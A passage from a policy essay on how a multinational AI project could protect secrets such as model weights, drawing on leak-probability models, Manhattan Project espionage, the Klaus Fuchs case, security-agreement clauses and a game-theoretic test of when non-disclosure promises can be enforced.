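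Even after the correction, Grimes treats the chance of at least one leak in a year as if it were the average number of leaks, so that average can never exceed one in his model. This hardly matters at low rates, but at his highest rate, the basic formula gives a 97% chance of a leak for 3,000 people, while his gives 93%.

### Why one method gives 90% and the other 6%

If nine governments each have a 5% annual risk of leaking, the chance of at least one leak within five years is 90%. For 3,000 people at Grimes's lowest rate, it is 6%. The gap comes from the assumed leak rates, not the formulas. If the 3,000 people are divided equally among the nine governments, each government has 333 of them, and a 5% risk per government amounts to about 154 leaks per million people per year. That is 38 times Grimes's lowest rate but still below his highest, which comes from the FBI case. If that case is typical,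 5% underestimates the risk.

The insiders in Grimes's cases told the public. A spy tells one foreign government and tries to keep everybody else from finding out, so data like his never include successful espionage. They also omit stolen passwords and a minister's decision to share a file with an ally. The 6% is therefore best read as a low estimate of the chance that a member of staff makes the project's secret public. Grimes's cases have almost no bearing on the chance that a rival obtains the weights.

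Hagen also disputes the assumption that one leak is enough. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The press reported it and Congress took an interest, but little changed until Snowden came forward seven years later. The objection is good when the secret is a misdeed, because an allegation has an effect only if people believe it. It is much weaker for model weights, which work for anyone who has the file.

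### Unequal and connected partners

Real partners differ in how well they guard secrets. Suppose eight governments each have a 1% chance of leaking in a year and a ninth has a 20% chance. The group's risk is 26% a year. Removing the ninth government would lower it to 8%, while removing one of the other eight would lower it only to 25%.

Improving the weak member's security is politically easier than excluding it, but less effective. Cutting its risk from 20% to 10% would lower the group's risk to 17%, achieving about half the reduction that exclusion would. Halving the risk of all eight strong members would lower the group's risk only to 23%. A project that spreads its security budget evenly among the members therefore wastes most of it.

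The weak party may be the developer rather than a government. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but stopping a determined state requires the fourth or fifth. Companies may have improved since then, but an official should ask for evidence of improvement before focusing on how reliable other governments are.

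The kind of common flaw that threatens split keys can also expose full copies held by several governments at once. Suppose each of nine governments still has a 5% yearly risk of a leak, but two percentage points of it come from a flaw they all share. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 26%, rather than the 37% for independent risks, because the leaks tend to fall in the same year. Assuming independence therefore overstates the chance of a first leak but understates how many copies will be lost if one occurs. Under threshold custody, by contrast, a shared flaw raises the risk of a leak.

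### What got out of the Manhattan Project

The American project to build the first atomic bomb had foreign partners and tight security. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, the project's official history records more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people. The history also lists about 100 suspected espionage cases and more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling secret material.

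Most of the leaks seem to have been accidents. In 1943, for example, several Protestant clergymen in the American South preached about the devastating energy in uranium-235. Investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless.

At Grimes's lowest rate, 100,000 informed people would produce about one leak every two and a half years. The investigators counted many more because they included any information that reached an unauthorized person, however minor, whereas Grimes counted only leaks that exposed the whole secret. An official has to decide which kind of leak to count before estimating p.

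Germany and Japan never penetrated the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union did, and learned enough to get its own bomb at least 12 to 18 months sooner, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a history on the website of the US Energy Department's scientific information office. All three faced the same security measures, so p depends on who is trying to obtain the information as well as on who holds it. Soviet intelligence could draw on many Americans, Britons and émigrés who sympathised with communism. Germany also tried to build a spy network in the United States, but the authorities soon caught most of its agents.

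OSTI identifies three Soviet spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, and the army machinist David Greenglass. Two more scientists, Allan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo, spied from the project's Canadian branch. Investigators have never identified several other spies known only by code names.

The formula assumes that informed people leak independently of one another. The three spies at Los Alamos worked there at the same time without knowing of one another's spying, but all three were communists, so a vetting system that paid too little attention to political loyalties would probably have missed all of them. The formula also accounts only for the first leak, although later ones can be valuable. Hall's reports were less detailed than Fuchs's, but they helped the Soviet Union confirm that Fuchs's were genuine.

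Some of the leaks came from government offices far from any laboratory. Moscow first heard of British and American interest in a bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the US Army set up an organisation to build one. The source was probably John Cairncross, private secretary to a British official who saw some of the discussions. Donald Maclean, another British spy for Moscow, served in 1947 and 1948 as a liaison with the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the Manhattan Project's work. A realistic count of informed parties in an AI project therefore includes private secretaries, liaison staff and any AI agents that can read the files.

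### How Klaus Fuchs passed the checks

The United States relied on Britain's assurance when it admitted Fuchs to the Manhattan Project. The UK government history blog *What's the Context?* (2020) reports that he fled from Germany to Britain in 1933 and received security clearance in 1941 to work on the British bomb project. Late that year he offered his services to Soviet intelligence. When British scientists joined the Manhattan Project, Britain's mission assured its head, General Leslie Groves, that British security had cleared them all.

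According to declassified files from MI5, the British security service, one officer argued that Fuchs would be safer in America because he would find it hard to meet communists there, and the British decided not to tell the Americans too much about his background. Fuchs soon made contact with Soviet intelligence in New York. In 1947, when he was back in Britain, the Americans cleared him for another visit 16 days after the British requested it.

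He later worked at Harwell, the British nuclear research centre. MI5 reviewed his record there, including old allegations of communist activity, and found nothing incriminating, according to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*. American codebreakers exposed him by reading Soviet messages in a programme known as VENONA. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

For a joint project, the case shows the risk of relying on a partner's vetting. If each government's check misses one spy in ten, two independent checks together miss one in a hundred. But if the second government accepts the first one's clearance without investigating, they still miss one in ten. The sponsoring government also has a motive to withhold information that might embarrass it or keep its people off the project. A government that admits a partner's specialists should therefore ask for the evidence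 behind each clearance, or at least run its own check on those who will see the most valuable material.

Fuchs was one of 19 British scientists who worked at Los Alamos. It would be wrong to use 1 in 19 as the rate of spying among vetted foreign scientists, since people study this small group because it contained a famous spy. Hagen finds the same selection problem in Grimes's cases.

Undetected spies distort the record in the other direction. For about eight years, a count of known leaks would have included none from Fuchs. Hall's spying stayed hidden from the public for much longer. The FBI learned of it in the early 1950s, but he admitted nothing, and the government would not reveal its codebreaking in open court. Until the VENONA messages were released in the mid-1990s, people believed that Fuchs had been the only physicist spying at Los Alamos. The project's official history included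 a flattering page on its counterintelligence agents, as the Federation of American Scientists notes in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*.

### How numbers affect different kinds of leak

A single value for p combines different kinds of leaks, whose likelihood changes in different ways as the number of informed parties grows. An official will get a better estimate by separately assessing the risk from spies, careless staff, whistleblowers, people who change jobs, and governments that publish on purpose.

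The risk of espionage depends on how many people can reach something worth stealing, because an adversary may need only one of them. Adding a government that sees only test results does little to increase the risk to the weights, but adding one that runs its own copy increases it a great deal. Most of the atomic spies approached Soviet intelligence themselves, and they usually acted from conviction rather than for money, so higher pay would probably not have stopped them. A project with staff from nine countries has to consider nine sets of political loyalties, and more adversaries will find somebody sympathetic to recruit.

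Careless leaks increase with the number of people informed and with the number of meetings, messages and documents. Most reveal only fragments, which do little harm unless somebody assembles them. Manhattan Project investigators generally reprimanded careless employees, explained the penalties for espionage and warned them not to do it again. The project's official history credits employees' discretion mostly to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front. A multinational project in peacetime can't rely on either as much, so it will need to put more effort into training people and limiting what each person receives.

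Whistleblowing depends most on what the project does. All three of Grimes's cases involved abuses, so applying his rates unchanged to a project that gives its staff no reason to object would be a mistake. If a project behaves badly, the relevant number is how many people know about the bad behaviour.

Training methods leak far more through staff who change employers than through any of these channels. Leicht observes that such moves already prevent American laboratories from keeping any secret for long. If a tenth of a 3,000-person technical staff leaves each year, 300 people take their knowledge of the methods with them. By comparison, at Grimes's lowest rate, the same staff would produce one public leak in about 80 years.

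Leakage through this channel depends mainly on how many employees understand a method and how badly other companies want it, and little on the number of governments. Leicht's plan includes about 150 senior researchers on $5–8 million a year each, and a rival would try to recruit people like them first. He expects the channel to narrow because laboratories are separating their teams more strictly and AI agents are reducing the need to exchange information. Until then, a joint project should plan for its methods to stay secret for only a limited time and concentrate its strictest protection on the weights, which nobody can memorise.

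Governments also disclose information deliberately. In early 1944, Manhattan Project officials began preparing press releases and a history of the project for when they would have to announce the bomb. OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports* explains that they expected releasing selected facts to make it easier to protect the rest. Complete silence can also reveal a secret. In April 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov wrote to warn Stalin of the danger after noticing that British and American scientists had suddenly published much less about nuclear fission.

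How the number of members affects official disclosure depends on the rule for approving it. Suppose that each of nine governments independently has an even chance of wanting to publish a fact. If any member may publish alone, the probability of disclosure is 99.8%. If all nine must agree, it is 0.2%. Adding members therefore makes official disclosure more likely under the first rule and less likely under a unanimity rule, provided that the members obey it.

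### The case for informing more people

An official who cares only about preventing leaks will choose the smallest possible group, but a small group can do great harm before outsiders find out. Belfield recalls that the US government hid the Manhattan Project's funding from the Cabinet, the Vice President and Congress. He compares AI projects run by companies, by a single government, and by the United States with its allies. He ranks the single-government project first for security but last for resistance to misuse, and the allied project second for security but first for resistance to misuse. He bases these rankings on judgement rather than measurement, but the trade-off is plausible because misuse is harder to hide from partners who can object or leave.

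The basic formula also applies to this benefit. Suppose each informed government has a 10% chance per year of exposing an ongoing serious abuse. The chance that at least one exposes it within a year is then 27% with three governments and 61% with nine. At the 5% leak rate, going from three governments to nine also raises the yearly risk of a leak from 14% to 37%.

The gain in exposure, 34 percentage points, is larger than the increase in leaks, 23 points, but it matters only in years when there is an abuse to expose. If that happens in one year out of ten, the larger group is worthwhile only if exposing an abuse prevents at least six to seven times as much harm as a leak causes. This might well be true for a leak of test results, but it is much harder to believe for a leak of the weights of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

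People who look for abuse need to know what the project is using the model for, which tests it failed and who overruled the safety staff. They rarely need the most dangerous information. A project can therefore tell many people these things while giving very few access to the weights. Informing more people in this way raises the chance of exposing an abuse much more than it raises the chance of a catastrophic leak.

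Those people must also be able to get a response. Between 1992 and 1997, Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors about the FBI's forensic work, and they ignored him. Thomas Drake, an NSA employee, took his concerns about surveillance to Congress and went to a newspaper reporter only after the official channels had failed. To benefit from having more informed parties, a joint project should give them direct access to an overseer who can halt the work. This access also gives them less reason to go to the press.

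## Writing the non-disclosure promise

Partners must state in writing that an informed person may approach an overseer, because a promise of silence without exceptions would forbid it. Governments that exchange secrets normally make that promise in a security agreement, a treaty or arrangement by which each protects the other's classified information. A general security agreement neither commits a government to share classified information nor authorises it to do so, according to the US rules for defence contractors, which CustomsMobile reproduces. An official who wants members to read evaluation results therefore needs a separate text that grants them access.

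Electrospaces (2024), a specialist blog on intelligence, lists much the same provisions in Dutch and American security treaties, so a drafter can start from standard wording. But governments developed it for documents and weapons, and several of the usual clauses fit a training run badly.

### What the promise covers

Security agreements protect classified information, which in practice means information that a government has marked as secret. A company's model weights usually carry no government marking, so a partner could copy them without breaking the agreement. A government could bring the weights under the agreement by classifying them, but the developer would then need the government's permission to hire staff or sell the model abroad. In its agreement with Luxembourg, the UK government (2016) also accepted that classified information produced by a contractor belongs to one of the two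 governments. Few developers would agree to that for a model they had paid for. It is simpler for the agreement to list the items it covers and protect them whether or not anyone has marked them.

The list of protected information has to include what the partners make together. The UK's agreement with Belgium (UK government, 2023) covers British, Belgian and "jointly generated" classified information, including information that passes between contractors. If a joint AI project left out jointly generated information, each member could argue that it partly owned the finished model and could do as it liked with it.

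A partner with ordinary access to a model can collect millions of its answers and train a second model to imitate it, without obtaining its weights. The non-disclosure promise should therefore cover models trained on the protected model's outputs, as well as compressed versions and saved copies from partway through training. It should exempt reports of abuse made to the project's overseer.

### Matching classification levels

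Governments classify information on different scales, so the agreement needs a table that matches their levels. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Exchange of Classified Information with the EU* (2021) pairs EU SECRET with UK SECRET and EU RESTRICTED with the British marking OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. Britain dropped its own CONFIDENTIAL level in 2014, so British staff protect EU CONFIDENTIAL files as SECRET. Without the table, a clerk would have to guess, and could expose a file by choosing too low a level or keep it from people who need it by choosing one too high.

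The receiving government must not lower the classification level later. According to the Council of the European Union, under the EU's own rules no one may declassify a document or remove its markings without written consent from the body that produced it.

A matching table isn't enough to protect weights. Staff know from a SECRET marking which safe to use and whom to admit, but the weights of a model in training sit on thousands of chips and change constantly. The partners could agree on what kind of attacker a site must be able to stop, which is how RAND defines its five security levels, and write the required level into the agreement beside the marking.

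### Originator control

Originator control is the rule that a recipient may share information, or use it for a new purpose, only with the consent of the government it came from. Intelligence services call the limit on sharing the "third-party rule". Papers from 1948 in the US State Department's historical collection contain an early version, under which Britain was to seek American consent before releasing information of American or joint origin to other nations. In one of the papers, Britain, the Dominions and India counted as separate nations, so Commonwealth membership did not make a country part of the deal.

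Without the rule, information can spread widely without anyone breaking a promise. If each of nine members shares a file with five allies of its own, as many as 54 governments will hold it. If each government has an independent 5% chance of leaking the file in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year rises from 37% with nine holders to 94% with 54.

The rule on use matters just as much. An agreement published by Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs (2015) bars recipients from using classified information "for purposes other than those established by the originator". If the promise covered only disclosure, a member that received a model to find flaws in its own networks could use the model to break into someone else's without breaching it.

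Under originator control, it is unclear who counts as the originator of a jointly trained model. The weights come from a company's methods, several governments' data and funding from all the members. If every member counts as an originator, each has a veto. If nine governments would each independently approve a reasonable request 90% of the time, all nine would approve it only 39% of the time. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 23 September 2013 on the security rules* (2013), the Council takes over the originator's responsibility for a document when nobody can establish who the originator was. A joint project could similarly name its governing board as the originator of everything made jointly, with a voting rule for release, while each government keeps control of the files it contributed.

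National law limits the promise. In the agreement Ireland published, each party respects originator consent only "in accordance with its constitutional requirements, national laws and regulations". A court or parliament may therefore be able to force disclosure. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal ordered the release of seven paragraphs summarising American intelligence on the treatment of the detainee Binyam Mohamed, over the foreign secretary's objections. Drafters cannot remove this risk, but they can require each member to list in advance the laws under which its courts, auditors or legislators could demand project files. A member should also have to warn the originator as soon as such a demand arrives.

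### Vetting people and sites

Most agreements require both a security clearance and a reason to see the material. In the US-Ireland agreement on military information, published by Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, no one gains access "solely by virtue of rank, appointment, or security clearance". This rule stops a curious minister, or a cleared officer from another department, from seeing a model's test results. Without it, the number of people who see the material grows with the number of cleared people, which in a large government can be enormous.

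Some agreements also restrict access by nationality. Under one Dutch defence arrangement, the recipient needs written consent before it shows anything marked CONFIDENTIAL or higher to a citizen of a third country, even one who works for its own contractor (Overheid.nl, *Security Implementing Arrangement for Operations*, 1990). AI developers recruit worldwide, so copying this clause could disqualify much of a project's technical staff unless the project obtained consent for each person. A better clause for a joint project would let the members approve named people for named categories of information, and apply the nationality rule only to staff who can access readable weights.

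Standard agreements generally accept a partner's security clearances without the evidence behind them, as the United States did with Britain's clearance of Klaus Fuchs. An agreement for an AI project should add a right to see that evidence, at least for clearances of staff who work near the model weights.

Buildings need approval too. In its agreement with Hungary, the UK government (2026) defines a facility clearance as an official finding that a contractor can protect classified information and has suitable security in place. The definition of a facility includes universities and laboratories. The EU goes further and sends assessment visits to outside countries that receive its classified information. American officials survey whether a partner can protect secrets before they conclude an agreement, and treat the agreement itself as a statement of the partner's intent. This distinction is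 useful because a host state could sign in good faith and still have a badly guarded data centre.

Clauses that rely on governments vetting individuals or companies signing contracts do not fit AI agents, which may read more project files in an hour than an employee does in a year. The agreement should name the organisation responsible for each agent and limit which files the agent can open and where it can send what it has read.

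### Subcontractors

Besides its operator, a data centre depends on companies that maintain the cooling, repair the chips, and supply guards or monitoring software. If the promise binds only governments, a technician from a repair company may have no duty to the partners to keep what they learn secret. The agreement should oblige each government to write the same duties into every contract, and each contractor to pass them on to its own suppliers.

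Ownership is a second gap, because a company registered in a member country may belong to investors elsewhere. Standard American wording for joint defence programmes therefore forbids disclosure to any firm owned or controlled by a person or organisation from a third country, unless the government that provided the information consents. If a host state's data-centre companies have foreign shareholders, this clause may determine who can run the site.

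Companies can't follow rules they haven't seen, and some general security agreements are classified. The American rules give contractors a way to consult those texts for official purposes. The UK government (2025) agreement with Portugal offers a practical alternative, a "project security instruction", which is a single set of requirements for one programme. For a training run, such an instruction could set out for the repair company, in a few pages, which rooms its staff may enter and what happens to a broken chip.

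### Reporting losses

A partner government that has lost a file has strong reasons not to report it, because the report would be embarrassing and the government may lose future access. Without a duty to report, the owner may learn of the theft only when a rival uses the stolen material, long after the owner could have changed passwords or replaced key shares.

Britain and Luxembourg define a security incident as an act or omission that breaks national law and "may result in" unauthorised access, disclosure or destruction. The word "may" is worth copying, because a partner must then report an unlocked server room before anyone has proved a theft. The reference to national law is dangerous in a hosting arrangement. If the host's law lets its security service enter a data centre and copy a disk, doing so is not an incident under this definition and need not be reported. An AI agreement should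 define an incident as any access that the agreement does not permit.

### Disputes and the chemical weapons model

Security agreements between two governments typically require them to settle disputes by consultation, without courts or outside arbitrators. This works tolerably well between close allies because both want to keep exchanging information. In a project with nine members, a member may accuse the project's own staff of a breach, and then there is no pair of governments to consult.

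The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a more developed system. Its inspectors enter commercial chemical plants, where they may see valuable processes, so the negotiators added a Confidentiality Annex. The treaty's inspection body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), may ask only for the minimum information it needs. Its staff sign individual secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. The OPCW must notify a country's government at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that country.

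If there is good reason to suspect a breach, the director-general must investigate. He can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. If a dispute over a breach involves both a member state and the organisation, it goes to a standing commission appointed by the members. The Annex gives the commission no power to award damages and exempts the organisation from liability for breaches by its staff. So a chemical company that lost a process worth a billion dollars could see an inspector punished but would recover nothing from the OPCW.

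No case before the commission is publicly known. This could mean that inspectors have kept companies' secrets well, or that states with a grievance see little point in complaining, since a complaint would confirm the value of the lost information and bring no compensation. The director-general has made more use of his powers. After internal documents on a 2018 attack in Douma, Syria, became public, he ordered an inquiry, which concluded in 2020 that two former inspectors had violated their duty of confidentiality. Critics of the organisation treated the men as whistleblowers. The leaked documents had cast doubt on a report by the director-general's own organisation. An AI project could avoid putting its head in this position by giving such inquiries to someone outside the management.

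An AI project could copy the Annex's limits on what inspectors may request and its advance notice of clearances. It would also need something the Annex lacks, such as a member-financed fund to compensate a developer or tenant whose secrets leak through the verifier.

### Duties that survive withdrawal

If a member's non-disclosure duties end when it leaves, a government can resign and then publish or sell what it has learned. The normal solution is for the duties to continue after a member leaves, as they did when Britain left the EU. The terms of departure kept EU law on classified information in force for material Britain had already obtained, and the two sides concluded a new treaty for future exchanges, the Council of the European Union's *Agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2021). Similarly, a party can leave NATO's 1997 agreement on the security of information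 on a year's notice, but it remains bound by obligations it has already taken on.

The non-disclosure promise should last for different periods for different items, and for weights it should last as long as anyone could misuse them. Agreements often require a departing party to return or destroy what it holds, but nobody can confirm that the last copy of a digital file is gone. Technical controls that keep members from ever holding readable weights are a stronger safeguard, because a departing member then has none to return. The project can also issue new key shares to the remaining members on the day a member leaves.

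### Choosing the instrument

The same clauses can appear in very different legal forms. These are the main options for a hosting or funding arrangement:

| Instrument | Main advantage | Main gap for AI training | Usual response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral security agreement | Tested wording; often already in force | Covers classified files, seldom a company's weights | Consultation; less sharing |
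| NATO or EU rules | One standard for many governments | Leaves out most host states in the Gulf and Asia | Internal inquiry; national prosecution |
| Intelligence third-party rule | Fast and flexible | The text is often secret, so outsiders can't rely on it | The originator stops sharing |
| Company contract backed by governments | Binds the firm that runs the site | Does not restrain the host state itself | Damages; loss of export licences |
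| Political declaration | Quick to sign; sets common terms | Creates no duty to keep a particular secret | Diplomatic protest |

If every pair of governments needs its own bilateral agreement, nine governments need 36 agreements and 20 need 190. The terms may differ slightly, so a file could be subject to stricter rules in one country than in another. A shared set of rules, like that of NATO or the EU, avoids this. The EU system can also extend to outsiders, but the Council decides separately on each release of its own classified information, weighing the content, the recipient's need to know and the advantage to the EU. Case-by-case approval works for reports but is too slow for a stream of results from a running model.

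The third-party rule depends more on habit and mutual need than on text. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* describes a campaign to obtain the agreements behind the alliance. The campaigners had not seen the current agreement, and they found the US government inconsistent about which agreements of this kind it publishes. Five countries with decades of shared work can operate this way, but a new partner such as a Gulf host would have to accept obligations without knowing their full history, and its investors could not examine those obligations.

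Contracts bind the company that controls access to the facility, and governments can back them, as they did with the assurance agreement between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. But a contract with a company gives the developer no claim against a host government that orders the company to grant access. A workable arrangement will therefore combine a treaty that binds the host state with contracts that bind the companies on its territory, both covering the same list of protected items.

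### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the newest text in this field with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the UK. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) has the full text. The signatories want to safeguard sensitive goods, software and knowledge, as well as critical infrastructure, including ports, energy supplies, communications networks and digital platforms. They also count "unauthorized exposure of the data flowing through them" as a harm, which could include exposure of a tenant's files in a host's data centre.

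The declaration doesn't legally bind anyone to keep a secret. The governments "declare our common understanding" and call protection "a shared endeavor". The text has no rules on who may read what, no penalties, no procedure for disputes and no date of entry into force. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the signatories will work together to stop theft and smuggling, which is a firmer commitment than the text makes. On enforcement, the signatories reaffirm only the importance of cooperating on their "respective policies", so each government continues to apply its own law.

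Even the subject of the text is a little uncertain. The text refers throughout to "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI, and a footnote adds that for some participants this means artificial intelligence. That ambiguity is tolerable in a declaration, but in a binding agreement, a partner accused of leaking could argue that the model in question fell outside the term.

The list of signatories is more promising than the wording. It includes the main supplier state and two Gulf states that want to host data centres, the UAE and Qatar. Five of the nine founders in Forethought's plan signed. Two more, Germany and the Netherlands, were expected to sign the following week along with Sweden and the European Commission, according to a Financial Times report cited by A News. The signatories also proposed five working groups, and the one on security and resilience could turn the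 common understanding into the clauses above, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the declaration leaves implementation open.

### Whether better secrecy brings in more information

Strict confidentiality rules take time and money, and they make it harder for the public to judge a verifier. The best evidence that these rules are worthwhile comes from Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020). The two political scientists consider a government that knows of a violation but hesitates to report it because the report would reveal how its spies or satellites found out. They argue that an international body able to keep secrets can solve this problem, since it can act on the information without spreading it.

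Carnegie and Carson's main test concerns the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They collected data on when states gave the agency intelligence and found that states shared more after it strengthened its protection of such material. In a second analysis, of the known cases of nuclear proliferation, they link the change to fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The book extends the argument to trade, foreign investment and war crimes, using interviews and archives as well as statistics. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia is an example of the mechanism in a court. Its Rule 70 amounted to originator control, since it let a government give the prosecutor confidential leads on condition that he would not disclose them without its consent.

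The nuclear result is persuasive evidence of the direction of the effect, but weaker evidence of its size. Governments had other reasons to share more, because the Cold War had just ended and the agency gained stronger powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. Nobody has tested the argument on AI. It applies most directly to a verifier that wants tips from national intelligence services about smuggled chips or undeclared training runs, and much less to the developer's own secrets, which the verifier obtains through inspection.

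Carnegie and Carson also point out a drawback, which is that states with good intelligence gain influence because they choose what to pass on. In an AI arrangement, the supplier state would probably know the most about where chips go, and could report a rival's violations while staying silent about a friend's. A verifier that accepts secret tips therefore needs the right to start its own inspections, so that its agenda doesn't depend on what one government chooses to tell it.

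## When a non-disclosure promise can be enforced

Security agreements usually leave disputes to consultation, so a government that leaks a partner's secret usually can't be taken to court. It may still fear losing what the partner provides, such as chips, access to models or intelligence. That fear protects a secret only if the partner would probably detect the leak and would then withhold something worth more than what the government gained by leaking.

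### Four conditions and a test

For a threat of punishment to work, the injured party must notice the leak and trace it to the right member. It must also have a penalty available and be willing to impose it, although doing so usually hurts the injured party as well. Finally, the penalty must outweigh what the leaker gained, after allowing for the chance of going unpunished.

Game theorists combine these conditions in a model of repeated dealings, in which parties keep a bargain because they want it to continue. Suppose membership brings a government a benefit worth B each year, and it can leak a secret once for a gain of G. Its partners catch it with probability q and expel it from the following year on. The discount factor d is the value today of a dollar that arrives next year, so at d = 0.9 that dollar counts as 90 cents. An expelled member loses benefits worth

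Bd + Bd² + Bd³ + … = Bd/(1 − d)

and a member therefore keeps the secret if

G < qBd/(1 − d)

In an invented example where B is $2 billion and d is 0.9, future membership is worth $18 billion. If the chance of being caught is 0.3, the member keeps any secret it could sell for less than $5.4 billion, and this threshold rises to $14.4 billion if the chance is 0.8. A leak worth more than $18 billion is profitable even if the partners are certain to catch it.

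The threshold falls quickly when membership may not last:

| Future of the membership | Threshold at q = 0.3 | Threshold at q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Continues indefinitely | $5.4 billion | $14.4 billion |
| 10% chance each year of ending for unrelated reasons | $2.6 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 30% chance each year of ending for unrelated reasons | $1.0 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Ends in two years anyway | $1.0 billion | $2.7 billion |

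An agreement therefore protects secrets poorly when it is about to expire. If a host's access to chips has an end date, as the UAE's does, the supplier state should settle the renewal well before then or expect its threats to lose force.

The value of q is easy to overestimate because it is the product of several probabilities. Suppose the partners have an 80% chance of noticing that a secret is out, a 60% chance of tracing it to the member responsible and a 60% chance of agreeing to act. That member then faces punishment only 29% of the time. Tracing is especially hard when nine governments hold identical copies of a file, since a leaked copy could have come from any of them.

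Shifting the burden of proof can make tracing easier. A US export rule of November 2026 requires chip exporters to find out who uses the foreign data centres they supply. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), if a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, the rule presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. A secrecy agreement could likewise treat a member's refusal to hand over its access logs as evidence of a breach.

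Threats of harsh penalties are often hard to believe. A supplier state that expels a host loses chip sales, and its own developers may lose the data centre in which they train. After a leak, both sides may prefer to carry on, and a host that expects this will take the threat less seriously. Milder penalties can deter as much if the partners are sure to impose them. In the example, a two-year suspension costs the member $3.4 billion. Expulsion would cost it $18 billion, but if the partners would carry it out only one time in five, the expected cost is $3.6 billion.

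The test assumes that a government leaks on purpose. A careless government gains nothing from a leak, but a penalty still gives it a reason to pay for guards and software. If better security would cut its yearly chance of a leak from 5% to 1%, and the partners would trace 80% of leaks and punish them with expulsion, the improvement is worth about $580 million a year to that government. The penalty would also give it a reason to hide an accidental leak. Partners can weaken that incentive by treating promptly reported leaks far more leniently than concealed ones.

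### Why weights are harder to protect with threats

Suppose a project's secrets are worth $20 billion to an outsider. If the secrets are the weights of one model, a member can hand over everything in a single transfer. It would gain more than the $18 billion it would lose if expulsion were certain, so no improvement in detection will deter it.

If the same value arrives in ten yearly instalments of $2 billion, as new test results and improvements to training methods, the member can sell only the current instalment before its partners can react. Each sale risks all its future benefits for $2 billion, well below the threshold of $5.4 billion even when detection is poor. Planning to sell every instalment is no more attractive, because the member risks expulsion again each year.

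A government that has copied the weights also loses less if its partners expel it. If half the benefit of membership is the use of the model, expulsion takes away only the other half, and at q = 0.8 the threshold drops from $14.4 billion to $7.2 billion. Expulsion is a larger penalty if the project regularly produces better models, because the former member's copy becomes outdated. It is also larger if the former member needs the project's chips to run its copy.

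The gain from a stolen frontier model could easily exceed these figures. Leicht puts the cost of a project without the United States at about $500 billion. If a copy of the model were worth only 5% of that, or $25 billion, membership would have to be worth $3.5 billion a year to each government to protect it at q = 0.8, and $9.3 billion a year at q = 0.3. It might be worth that much to some members, but probably not to a small funder. A project can therefore reasonably rely on the threat of exclusion to protect test results and schedules, but it should keep members from holding readable weights.

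### Britain's two promises about the atomic bomb

The wartime agreement between Britain and the United States shows how such a threat works and what it fails to prevent. Roosevelt and Churchill signed it in Quebec in August 1943. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* reproduces the third article, in which both sides promised not to pass information about Tube Alloys, the code name for Britain's bomb project, to third parties "except by mutual consent".

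Britain had already promised some of that information to France. Hans von Halban, a physicist who had worked in Paris with Frédéric Joliot-Curie, escaped to Britain in 1940 and later joined the Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal. His Paris team held patents on nuclear reactors. According to *Quebec Agreement*, an article on a user-written Fandom history site, Britain had secretly agreed with von Halban to give France nuclear information after the war in return for free use of some of these patents. The Americans learned of this in 1944 and objected that it violated the rule on third parties.

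Late that year, after the liberation of Paris, von Halban went to see Joliot-Curie, to whom he was supposed to give only a bare outline of the work. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had agents question von Halban when he returned to London. Groves concluded that von Halban had disclosed vital information, developed with American money, which Britain held only under the Quebec arrangements. Isegoria's *France acquired a bargaining power out of all proportion* reprints Groves's account. Groves had opposed such contacts and distrusted Joliot-Curie, so he may have exaggerated what France learned, but his account shows how quickly the Americans identified von Halban as the source.

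The conditions for enforcement were unusually good because the United States knew about the disclosure, knew who had made it, and could withhold information that Britain badly wanted. France, the weaker partner, could not impose a comparable penalty, so Britain, at Churchill's urging, broke its obligations to France to keep the Americans satisfied.

The threat changed what Britain did next, but Joliot-Curie still had the information. The French also learned about the work from other people. According to the Nuclear Museum, a French scientist from the Montreal team warned General Charles de Gaulle that the Americans were working rapidly on a bomb. After the liberation, von Halban and several French colleagues gradually returned to France. One of them, Jules Guéron, led the chemistry unit at the country's new atomic energy commission.

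Before any information moves under an AI agreement, each member should list the promises it has already made to other governments, companies and individual scientists about the same subject. The partners can then resolve any conflict while they can still do so by changing the agreement's wording. If Britain had disclosed its bargain with von Halban before August 1943, the Americans could have insisted on an exception for the French or a smaller role for them in Montreal.

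### How the United States dropped its own promise

Britain soon became the weaker partner. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill signed a memorandum at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. They agreed that full collaboration on Tube Alloys, for military and commercial purposes, should continue after the defeat of Japan until both governments agreed to end it. After Roosevelt died the following April, American officials couldn't find their copy, and the British had to send them one. Someone had filed the American copy with naval papers, apparently because the code name sounded like ships' equipment.

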